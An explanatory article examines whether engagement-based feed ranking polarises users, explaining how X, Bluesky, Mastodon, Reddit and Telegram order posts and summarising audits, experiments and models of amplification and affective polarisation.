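# Does engagement ranking polarise people? Evidence from platforms that rank less

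## What is being compared: feeds ranked for engagement and feeds that are not

Large social media platforms such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) carry far more posts than anyone can read, so they use software to order posts for each reader. Most of them rely mainly on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or linger on them. Many people suspect that this practice drives political polarisation. In their account, posts that make readers angry at the other side draw reactions, the ranking moves those posts up, and people who see more of them come to dislike their opponents more. Each of these steps is a separate claim that could be true even if the next is false.

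The effects of ranking are difficult to test from outside a platform. A company can show two random halves of its users different rankings and compare the results, but independent researchers mostly cannot. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, describe the big platforms as walled gardens, where outsiders cannot change the ranking or see records of what it showed to whom, except in a few experiments that companies ran with academics they chose. They also argue that observation alone is of limited use, because users' behaviour and the ranking influence each other.

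An obvious shortcut is to look at platforms that rank less. If the suspected harms are smaller where ranking is weaker, ranking looks like a cause. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has a reverse-chronological home feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Bluesky, which started in 2019 as a research project at Twitter, offers one too. Both platforms work much like Twitter, with short posts, replies, likes and reposts, and both leave their data open to researchers while the larger companies have been closing theirs off. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (Di Cursi, Passarella and colleagues, 2024), a study of Mastodon users' social circles, says in passing that Mastodon and its sister networks generally don't use algorithms to curate content, which removes a direct source of algorithmic bias.

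Researchers call a difference in conditions a natural experiment when they did not create it but can use it as if someone had assigned it. A typical case is a law that takes effect on only one side of a border, provided people did not move because of it. Differences between platforms fit this description only loosely, because people choose Mastodon or X themselves, and their politics may influence the choice.

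Researchers disagree about what these comparisons show. Some take them as support for the claim that engagement ranking polarises people. Others hold that users and their networks produce the same patterns without engagement ranking, and a third group doubts that comparing platforms can isolate the effect of ranking. Assessing any of these views requires knowing how the feeds differ, and they differ less than the popular phrase "no algorithm" suggests.

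### From candidate posts to a score

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the basic procedure behind a ranked feed in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), drawing on published research, company documents and internal Facebook papers that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. The software first makes a quick, rough selection of a few hundred candidates from all the posts, because scoring every post for every reader would take far too long. A model then predicts how the reader would react to each candidate, mostly from how similar people responded to similar posts in the past. The software combines the predictions for each post into one number, sorts the posts by that number, and makes some final adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

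Platforms predict engagement, such as likes and replies, because they can measure it immediately for every post. A company presumably cares more about revenue and whether people come back next month, but nobody can trace either of those to the decision to show one post at one moment. Engagement therefore stands in for those goals, and Narayanan adds that the developers know this.

X publishes code and documentation for its main feed, so there is a concrete case to look at. In the release of May 2026, X (2026) takes candidates from two pools: recent posts by accounts the reader follows, and posts from the rest of the network that a model matches to the reader's history. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts by blocked accounts. For each survivor the model estimates fifteen probabilities, among them the chance that the reader will like the post,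 reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger on it, block its author or report it. Then comes the weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The Σ means that the software multiplies each predicted probability by the weight for that action and adds up the results. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's score. X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from outside the reader's network.

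An example with invented numbers, including the weights, shows how much depends on the weights. Post A is a photograph of a repaired footbridge, and Post B is a jab at the other party.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance of action | Post B: chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0040 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| Block the author | −50 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| **Score** | | **0.0120** | **0.0190** |

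Post A, the footbridge, gets 0.0080 from likes and 10 × 0.0004 = 0.0040 from replies, for a total of 0.0120. Post B, the jab, gets 0.0040 from likes and 10 × 0.0020 = 0.0200 from replies, and loses 50 × 0.0001 = 0.0050 for blocks, for a total of 0.0190. B therefore ranks first, even though readers are twice as likely to like A. If a reply counted the same as a like, A would score 0.0084 and B 0.0010. With these probabilities, B ranks first only when a reply is worth more than about 5.6 likes. A reverse-chronological feed would put the newer post first, whatever the scores.

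The reply term is the awkward one. A grateful reply and a furious reply both count as replies, and X's list of predicted actions has a single entry for them. (Some of the furious readers will also block or report, which is what the negative weights are for, but a person can enjoy an argument without blocking anyone.)

X's documentation omits the actual weights, a gap that PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* pointed out after an earlier release in January 2026. Older evidence at least indicates which actions count for more. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, an accompanying file gave replies far more weight than likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's CSMaP. In 2018 Facebook began to rank by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the same form, further adjusted for how close the reader was to the author. Narayanan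 reports from the leaked documents that a reshare at first counted thirty times as much as a like. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5, which left comments with by far the most weight. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments, but the leaked documents don't settle whether it did.

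By Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, so the model's predicted probabilities of engagement are tiny and mostly wrong about any one reader. Any influence the ranking has comes from the combined effect of very many small nudges, and from people not seeing everything. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. At that rate, the order of the posts determines what people see even if the software never adds or removes one.

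### How the comparison platforms order posts

A post can reach a reader because the reader follows its author, because someone the reader follows passed it on, or because the platform's software selected it. Narayanan calls these the subscription, network and algorithmic models, and stresses that real platforms mix them. A platform's mix of models, its defaults and its sorting rules make up its ranking regime, the whole set of rules by which it selects and orders posts.

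Mastodon comes closest to the popular picture of an unranked feed. Its front page, *Social networking that's not for sale*, promises a home feed with no algorithms or ads, in which posts from followed accounts arrive in chronological order. *What are the Local, Federated and Home timelines?*, an unofficial user guide from Fedi.Tips, confirms that people see this feed when they log in. The feed also contains boosts and posts with hashtags the reader follows. A boost reposts someone's post to the booster's followers, even if they have never heard of its author.

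Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, describe three other feeds. The Local feed shows all public posts from the reader's own server, the Federated feed shows the public posts that the server has fetched from elsewhere, and the Explore feed shows trending posts. Local and Federated are chronological, while Explore sorts posts by a score computed from their age and the boosts and favourites (likes) they have received. This is a crude form of engagement ranking. It uses past reactions, whereas X uses predicted ones, and the score as Liu and colleagues describe it does not depend on who is reading.

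Clayton, in *On the Mastodon algorithm*, complains that both the people who promise "no algorithms" on Mastodon and the people who mock that promise confuse how it selects posts for a home feed with how it orders them. The ordering is as simple as it could be. The selection depends on follows, hashtags and boosts. Boosts matter a great deal here because they let an angry post spread from follower to follower across the whole network without any software scoring it. Twitter worked almost exactly this way until it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Each Mastodon server's administrators write its rules and can cut off contact with other servers, so two users who follow similar people may still have access to different posts. The app also matters a little. One of the apps that Liu and colleagues examined lets people hide boosts, and another regroups posts into threads.

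**Bluesky** is harder to classify because it offers several feeds ranked in different ways. Its Following feed is reverse-chronological, but its Discover feed is not. When Discover launched in 2023, the company described it as a mix of trending posts, updates from followed accounts and posts from near the reader's social network (Tubefilter 2023, *Decentralized Twitter alternative Bluesky rolls out an optional Discover feed*). Discover can show any public post to strangers, which bothered enough people that Bluesky added a setting in August 2026 to keep one's posts out of it (Bell 2026, *Bluesky has a new setting to help you avoid accidentally going viral*; Blake 2026, *Bluesky Will Hide Your Posts From Discover If You Ask*). Improving Discover was also a priority in the company's plans for 2026 (Çelebi 2026, *Bluesky reveals 2026 roadmap prioritizing Discover feed*).

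Sources disagree about which of the two a new user sees first. Quelle and Bovet (2025), in *Bluesky*, a study of about five million accounts with data up to May 2024, say the default is a reverse-chronological feed of the user's connections. EFF, a digital rights group, also says the default feed is chronological. But Baig, in *What to know about Bluesky*, a beginner's guide, says the default is Discover. The most likely explanation is that the default changed. Suder (2025), a developer who writes software for Bluesky, says that people who joined after May 2024 see Discover first. This is not a company announcement, but it is consistent with Quelle and Bovet's account, since their data end that month.

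If he is right, Bluesky users in a 2023 study and those in a 2025 study may well have been reading different kinds of feed, and describing the platform as chronological could be accurate only for the 2023 group. The change would also be closer to a natural experiment than the comparison between Mastodon and X. Two people who opened accounts a few weeks apart in the spring of 2024 would have started on different feeds for a reason unrelated to their politics, though either could have switched tabs the same day.

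Bluesky also lets anyone write a program that selects and orders posts, and offer the resulting custom feed to others. Knight Lab, a media research group, puts the number of such feeds at over 100,000 and the number of Bluesky users at over 44 million as of May 2026, though Quelle and Bovet found that uptake was limited. Many of the feeds are simple keyword filters, but some are full recommendation systems. One called For You, which about 72,000 people use, recommends posts liked by people who share the user's likes. Its creator runs it from a gaming PC at home (Willison, 2026). Another, MySky, had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. According to its developers in AT Protocol's *MySky*, it predicts engagement much as X does, but also scores each post for constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. The two scores count equally by default, and readers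 can adjust the balance with sliders. Some researchers have also built their own feeds.

MySky shows that a weighted sum does not have to reward engagement. It uses the same arithmetic as the footbridge example, with an extra term. Lowering the weight on constructiveness produces something close to a conventional engagement-ranked feed, on a platform that many people think does not have one.

**Reddit**, the best-known of the vote-ranked sites, is made up of topic communities called subreddits, where users vote posts up or down. The classic "hot" sort ranks posts by votes and age. According to mitodl, a software group that built a discussion site on Reddit's published code, the sort uses the logarithm of upvotes minus downvotes, and a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank level with one 12.5 hours younger. A new post with 10 net votes therefore ties with a 12.5-hour-old post that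 has 100 and a 25-hour-old post that has 1,000. The highest-scoring comments appear first by default, according to the introductory guide *What Is Reddit?*, and readers can switch to other orders, including a "controversial" sort that favours comments with many votes both up and down.

This is ranking by engagement in a sense, since votes are reactions, but it differs from X's version in ways that could matter for polarisation. Everyone in a subreddit who picks the hot sort sees the same order. In that code, downvotes lower the score and angry replies don't raise it. But a community that leans heavily one way can vote dissenting comments to the bottom of the page, where few people will read them.

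Reddit has since moved towards ranking posts with predictions about each user. According to the company, as quoted by Social Media Today, the home feed's "Best" sort used to rely on votes, the age of posts and the time a person spent in each community. The newer version on phones uses machine learning to tailor the order to each person. Researchers who treat Reddit as a vote-ranked platform therefore need to specify which feed they mean and from what period.

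**Telegram**, a messaging app, is at the unranked end of the range. One person or organisation posts in a channel, and subscribers receive every message in the order it was posted. No software scores the messages. They spread when people forward them from one chat to another, which makes the app a mixture of the subscription and network models. Order still has some influence, because the app lists chats by their latest message and a channel that posts constantly keeps returning to the top. Telegram also suggests similar channels to people who join one, which affects which channels they subscribe to but not the order of messages within a channel.

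The dominant platforms are not purely ranked. A commentary in Communications of the ACM observes that X and Threads (Meta's text-based network) provide some kind of chronological feed but push users hard towards the ranked one. On Facebook, group members can choose to see the most relevant posts or the newest, and a group's administrator can set the default, according to Meta's *Facebook Individual Group Feed AI system*. Nearly every platform in these comparisons has both some chronological order and some ranking. The platforms differ in which one people see first, how much people read in each, and whether the ranking relies on votes already cast or on predictions about the reader.

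### What amplification means as a number

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a post or type of post gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline. Researchers can express it as a ratio:

amplification ratio = exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hostile political posts fill 15 of every 100 places in someone's ranked feed, and would have filled 10 of every 100 in a reverse-chronological feed from the accounts that person follows, over the same hours. The ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that ranking did not change the share of hostile posts, and a ratio below 1 would mean that ranking reduced it. Since a feed has a limited number of places, some posts must lose places when others gain them. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, an introduction to a symposium on the subject, calls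 it inevitable that recommendation algorithms amplify some speech and suppress other speech. Amplification alone is therefore not evidence of harm, and a judgement about harm has to consider which posts gain and by how much.

The ratio between two feeds can depend on whether one counts the share of hostile posts or their number. If ranking keeps people scrolling for longer, a reader might see 15 hostile posts among 150 in the ranked feed and 10 among 100 in the chronological one. The share is 10% in both feeds, a ratio of 1, but the ratio of the numbers is 1.5. Someone worried about the mix of opinions would use the share, while someone worried about repeated exposure to abuse would use the number.

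The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed. This is a reasonable choice, but Narayanan points out that reverse-chronological order is also an algorithm, and far from neutral, because accounts that already have a large audience tend to gain a larger one and luck decides much of what goes viral. A chronological feed on X is also full of posts by people who have learned what does well in the ranked feed. Comparing the two feeds can therefore show the effect of sorting existing posts, but not what people would have written on a platform that had never ranked anything.

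An amplification ratio isolates the effect of ranking only if both feeds draw on the same stock of posts. X and Mastodon do not, because they have different authors writing about different things under different rules. If 15% of the posts that people see on X are hostile and 5% of those on Mastodon are, the quotient of 3 is therefore not an amplification ratio and does not show that ranking tripled the hostility.

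### Content, behaviour and feelings

People who argue about whether a platform "is polarising" often mean different outcomes. These fall into three kinds: the content people see (exposure), what they do, and how they feel about their opponents.

To study content, researchers record feeds and classify the posts in them, for example by whether they are political, which side they come from, or how hostile they are. Much of this work relies on a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely a post is to be rude or disrespectful. Researchers also apply this score to what users write, as a measure of behaviour. Other measures of behaviour include which news sites people link to and who replies to whom. Researchers can use replies and follows to map a network and look for echo chambers, parts of the network where people mostly meet views like their own. But a reply across party lines may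 be a conversation or an insult, and a network map alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Feelings require a survey. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one, and the standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which a respondent rates each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

affective polarisation = rating of own party − rating of opposing party

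Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 on the thermometer has a gap of 55 points. If their rating of the other party falls to 20, the gap grows to 60. If both ratings fall by 5 instead, the gap stays at 55, even though the person now thinks worse of both parties. Studies often report changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. If the gap has an SD of 25 points among the people in a survey, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points.

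These measures can give different results even on a single platform. Quelle and Bovet looked at the news sources that Bluesky users linked to and found no sign of polarisation, because almost everyone shared centre-left outlets. But when they looked at discussion of the Israel–Palestine conflict, they found two distinct clusters of users, who connected mostly with others in their own cluster. Neither measure covers how warmly users feel towards the party they oppose.

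A toxicity score measures incivility, so a low score does not show that polarisation is low. People can hold their opponents in contempt while writing polite posts, particularly on an echo platform, where most users share one political leaning and there are few opponents to be rude to. Conversely, two neighbours may swear at each other about a tax and each still rate the other's party at 50. Changing the ranking can even move toxicity and polarisation in opposite directions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested an alternative to Twitter's ranked feed that ordered posts by what users said they wanted to see. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the researchers warned that the same change might reinforce echo chambers.

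## The view that engagement ranking drives polarisation

People who hold this view argue that polarisation is a side effect of the companies' pursuit of engagement, even if nobody at Facebook or X wants users to hate each other. In their account, a model trained to predict reactions ranks attacks on the other side higher because they draw many reactions. Users then see more of these attacks, and after months of this they think worse of their opponents.

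Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks platforms misinterpret behaviour. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), he explains that people react to some posts because they agree and to others because they are furious, and platforms treat both reactions as a sign that they want more such posts.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. Several audits show that ranked feeds contain more hostility than chronological ones, and there is reasonable evidence that hostile posts draw reactions. There is much less evidence that the extra exposure has a lasting effect on how people feel about their opponents.

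### Why a ranking would favour hostility

Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress. Politicians got far more engagement when they attacked the other party than when they wrote about their legislative achievements. But on a ranked platform, a post can collect more likes because the software showed it to more people, so the likes are partly a result of the ranking they are supposed to explain. The likes may also reflect whom people chose to follow.

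The weights then determine how much each reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the values Twitter released in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A predicted reply therefore counted as much as 27 predicted likes, well over the 5.6 at which the jab overtook the footbridge in the invented example. X left the weights out of its documentation in May 2026 but published a set in August, in which the reply weight had fallen to 5.0.

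Whether a heavy weight on replies favours hostility depends on what people reply to. Li and Gao, who study misinformation, class replies as thoughtful engagement because writing one takes more effort than clicking a heart. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up about 46% of the engagement with tweets that linked to credible sources, and 33% of the engagement with tweets that linked to dubious ones. People who blame ranking for polarisation have hostile replies in mind.

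### Audits of ranked and chronological feeds

The largest audit, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), describes Twitter in 2020, under a ranking model that the company has since replaced. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old reverse-chronological feed, a control group that included nearly two million daily active accounts. The audit compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed, by counting how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

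In six of the seven countries (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States), the ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the amplification ratio was 2.67 for the Conservatives and 1.43 for the Liberals. In Britain it was 2.76 for the Conservatives and 2.12 for Labour. The researchers found the difference only in each party's combined reach and saw no link between party and amplification for individual politicians, which is possible because politicians in the same party can have overlapping audiences.

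These results bear on polarisation only indirectly, because ranking can favour one side without favouring hostility. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the popular version of the view. The results for US news outlets were more favourable to it. Using one set of media bias ratings, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking boosted partisan outlets more than centrist ones, but with a second set the most partisan left-wing outlets gained relatively little.

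All these figures may be too low, because users in the control group still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had found and shared. Ranking therefore affected both groups, which makes the measured difference between them smaller.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* comes closer to the question, because Smitha Milli and her colleagues measured hostility directly and asked readers how they felt. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

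Tweets from the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. (The SD measures how much tweets in the chronological feed vary, so it doesn't convert into points on a feeling thermometer.) Their writers also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones. By the usual conventions in psychology, 0.24 is a small effect and 0.75 a fairly large one. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD.

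To test whether people simply like this material, Milli's team asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. This combination of longer use and less-wanted political tweets is central to the view that engagement ranking drives polarisation.

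The researchers also produced the less hostile feed described earlier by reordering each person's twenty or so tweets according to these answers. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about the two sides afterwards. This weakens the case for reducing polarisation by asking people what they want to see. It may also mean that total hostility is the wrong measure and that insults aimed at the other side cause most of the polarisation, although the study was not designed to test that. A variant that used hostility to break ties had far fewer hostile tweets and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

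The participants were more likely to be Democrats (56%) and under 35 (53%) than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey (43% and 33%). The main political effects still held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

#### Two audits of X

Newer evidence comes from X during and just after the 2024 US election campaign. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (PNAS, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the ranking promotes what people care about. They surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. They then looked at which posts from followed accounts X had promoted into the main feed, For You. Because they used only posts from followed accounts, the comparison isolates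 the effect of ranking fairly well.

For each user, the researchers ranked the values by how much the person cared about them. This ranking had a correlation of 0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts from followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. Its correlation with how strongly X promoted the values was −0.15, so X tended to promote posts that expressed values its users cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

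To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts matched users' values well in both parties. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement but carried the heavy weight described above. The researchers therefore propose a "flywheel" in which a Democrat argues with a post, X treats the argument as a sign of interest and shows more such posts, and the Democrat argues with those too.

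The data on replies are too weak for this to demonstrate how ranking learns from anger. The analysis of personal engagement rests on 961 reactions from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, that is about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data. They also measured values, and a post about respecting tradition need not be angry. The word "ragebait" comes from the coverage, although Epstein did speak of a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026). He also described the study there as observational.

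Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, measured hostile content itself, using artificial users. The language model GPT-4o ran 1,120 accounts on X, each with one of 14 personas that fixed its age, background and political outlook. For 24 days from Election Day 2024, each account read both the For You feed and the reverse-chronological Following feed, so differences between accounts can't explain differences between the feeds. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on.

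The table gives the results as amplification ratios. The shares for the For You feed follow from multiplying the Following share by the ratio.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Ratio, all accounts | Ratio, left-leaning accounts | Ratio, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.39 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.26 |
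| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

A post is "toxic" if its toxicity score is above 0.5, and "polarising" if it sets social or political groups against each other in moral terms. Three of the ratios below 1 can't be told apart from no effect: toxic posts for right-leaning accounts, left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, and left-leaning posts for all accounts together.

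The ratio of 1.80 for toxic posts is the most striking number here, and it fits the PNAS finding that X serves Democrats worse. It fits the flywheel less well, because these accounts never replied to anything, so X can't have learned to send them toxic posts from their own arguments. X could still have generalised from similar users who do argue, or learned from the accounts' habit of opening replies. X also promoted right-leaning posts by about the same amount for both groups, which looks more like a platform-wide tilt than something learned about each reader. Such a tilt could explain some of the mismatch among Democrats without any personal feedback loop.

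The ratios also reflect more than ranking. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and the Following feed doesn't, so Morosini and colleagues describe their figures as the effect of switching feeds. All the accounts were new, the month was unusually political, and nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's selection of tweets resembles a person's.

X may have changed its ranking since then. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report on the PNAS study, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had adjusted its ranking and cut recommendations of enraging posts by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't easily check this, but giving replies less weight would be one way to make such a cut.

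### A model of the feedback loop

Audits show what a ranking promotes at one moment, but this view is about a feedback loop that builds over time. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a simple mathematical model of such a loop and then tested it on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

In the model, readers arrive one after another and see a list of ten news articles about the same event. Readers and articles each have a political position from −2 (strongly left) to 2 (strongly right). Each reader clicks on one article, and the chance of choosing a particular one depends on its place in the list and its politics:

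chance of a click ∝ β^(10 − rank) × preference for the article's position

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how much more attention an article gets for each place higher in the list. After clicking, the reader may also like or share the article.

The software then updates the article's popularity and puts the most popular articles at the top for the next reader. A click adds 1 point, and a like or share adds η more. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. Everyone sees the same list at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 left, centre and right readers have separate lists, each based only on that group's clicks.

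In the model, people click more on articles near the top, prefer articles from their own side, and like and share more if their views are extreme. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested these assumptions with 432 American participants, who read articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, and found support for all three. The effect of position was mild, with β at about 1.09, so the top article drew roughly twice as many clicks as the bottom one, other things being equal. The participants furthest to the left and right liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for the others.

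A small calculation shows how the loop starts. Suppose that 100 strongly left and 100 moderately left readers each click on an article that matches their own position. If only clicks count, both articles get 100 points. If η is 100, each like adds 100 points. Suppose that half of the strongly left readers and 35% of the moderates like their article. The strongly left article then gets 100 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 points and the moderate one 100 + 35 × 100 = 3,600. The more extreme article moves up, so the next moderate reader sees it first and is a little more likely to click on it. That click raises its score further. With separate lists, readers from the centre and the right can't move it back down.

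In simulations, extreme and one-sided reading both increased with η and λ. Personalisation had the larger effect on how far apart left and right readers' choices were. The researchers then recruited 1,534 people for an experiment with live rankings, in which each participant's clicks changed what later participants saw. They compared a shared list that counted only clicks with separate lists that also gave the 100-point bonus. With the separate lists, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist ones. Centrist articles had ranked near the top of the shared list, at 2.4 on average.

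The experiment is good evidence that this loop can occur with real people in only about 250 clicks. It doesn't separate the two ingredients, because participants got either both or neither, so the claim that personalisation matters more rests on the simulations. The settings were also extreme, since one like outweighed a hundred clicks. The neutral condition was a popularity ranking too, so the experiment compares two ways of ranking and doesn't test chronological order. D'Ignazi and colleagues say that they measured what people read and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

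### What the view predicts for platforms that rank less

If engagement ranking works as its critics believe, a person reading Mastodon's home feed should see fewer attacks on political opponents than they would in a feed ranked by predicted engagement, and should feel less hostile towards those opponents after a year or two. People who post on Mastodon should also have less reason to write attacks. Some attacks and hostility would remain, because Mastodon still has boosts and a person who follows angry accounts will read angry posts in any order.

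Reddit's "hot" sort should fall somewhere in between, because it rewards votes but shows everyone in a subreddit the same list. Based on D'Ignazi's simulations, the shared list should keep readers from drifting apart even though votes are a form of engagement. Subreddits complicate this, because people who join like-minded communities have already partly personalised what they see. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest Reddit, Bluesky and Wikipedia as test cases. The loop should be weaker on these platforms if the most partisan users don't dominate the liking and sharing.

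The view makes sharper predictions about changes within one platform, where the users stay the same. Bluesky users who mainly read Discover should see more hostility than similar users who stay on Following, as long as Discover rewards engagement as X does. Adding engagement ranking to a chronological feed should increase hostility, and removing it from a ranked feed should reduce it. Researchers have tried adding it on Bluesky. Finding little hostility on Mastodon would support the view only weakly, because its users may differ from those on other platforms.

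### From exposure to attitudes

Many sceptics accept the audits but still reject the conclusion. They point out that changing what people see doesn't necessarily change how they feel. Someone who has disliked the other party for twenty years has already heard most of the insults, and a few more per day may make no difference. Milli's team did ask about feelings, but they asked straight after each tweet whether it had made the reader feel better or worse about each side. Any irritation people reported then may have faded within days. People who have answered the same question about twenty tweets in a row may also be tired, or may have guessed what the researchers are looking for.

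The sceptics' best evidence comes from trials that measure attitudes over a longer period. In the best-known trial, run on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, Guess and colleagues found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one did not significantly change affective polarisation.

Defenders of the view reply that a trial can detect only part of the harm if it changes some users' feeds and leaves everyone else's alone. Milli and colleagues set out much of this argument. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts that people wrote for the ranked one, and they still follow accounts that the ranking may have introduced them to years before. On this argument, a result near zero is compatible with a large effect on the whole platform.

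That may explain why no effect was found, but it doesn't show that one exists, and it makes the view harder to refute. A recent experiment on X gives the view's defenders stronger evidence, because it found a change in feelings. Researchers moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Affective polarisation rose when participants saw more of these posts and fell when they saw fewer. So exposure can change attitudes, at least when researchers deliberately target this material. Ordinary engagement ranking targets it less precisely. In the audit with AI agents, engagement ranking was associated with a rise in polarising posts from 14% of the feed to about 18.5%, and the dispute is largely about whether that increase is big enough to matter.

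## The view that users and their networks produce the same patterns without ranking

In the audit with AI agents, 14% of the posts in X's chronological feed were polarising, even without engagement ranking. People who think critics blame the software for too much can cite this figure. They think users of any platform that allows posting and sharing will prefer news that suits their side, argue with strangers, follow people like themselves and pass on whatever annoys them.

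If a pattern appears on platforms without engagement ranking, such ranking is not necessary for it. One sound counterexample is enough to show this, and it hardly matters who the users are. Even if Mastodon's users are unusual, its home feed is still chronological. This makes the argument stronger than most comparisons between platforms, which need similar users on both sides.

This view is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies to one pattern at a time. Researchers have looked for several patterns on platforms that rank less: engagement with low-quality news, rude conversations, networks that split into camps, and user bases in which nearly everyone shares one leaning. None of the main studies surveyed people about their feelings toward political opponents.

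### Engagement with news on seven platforms

For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) gathered 10,966,502 posts that linked to news sites, mostly from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn and the right-leaning platforms Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. Each site had a quality score from 0 to 1 that combined ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the sites' political lean and checked its ratings against established measures. They counted likes and reshares as engagement.

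Comparing all the posts directly would have confused the effect of an article's quality with the effect of who shared it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann has a large following and Ben a small one. Ann shares nine articles from high-quality sites, which get 100 reactions each, and one from a low-quality site, which gets 107. Ben shares one high-quality article, which gets 10 reactions, and nine low-quality ones, which average 10.7. The ten high-quality posts average 91 reactions and the ten low-quality posts about 20, so high-quality articles seem to attract more reactions, even though Ann and Ben each got 7% more when they linked to a low-quality site.

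Mosleh and his colleagues therefore compared each user's posts with that user's other posts. For each platform they fitted a regression of roughly this form:

log(engagement + 1) = user's own baseline + b × quality of the linked site

The baseline absorbs everything stable about a user, such as a large following or a gift for catchy phrases. A negative b means that the same person gets fewer reactions for links to better sites. (The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating the result.)

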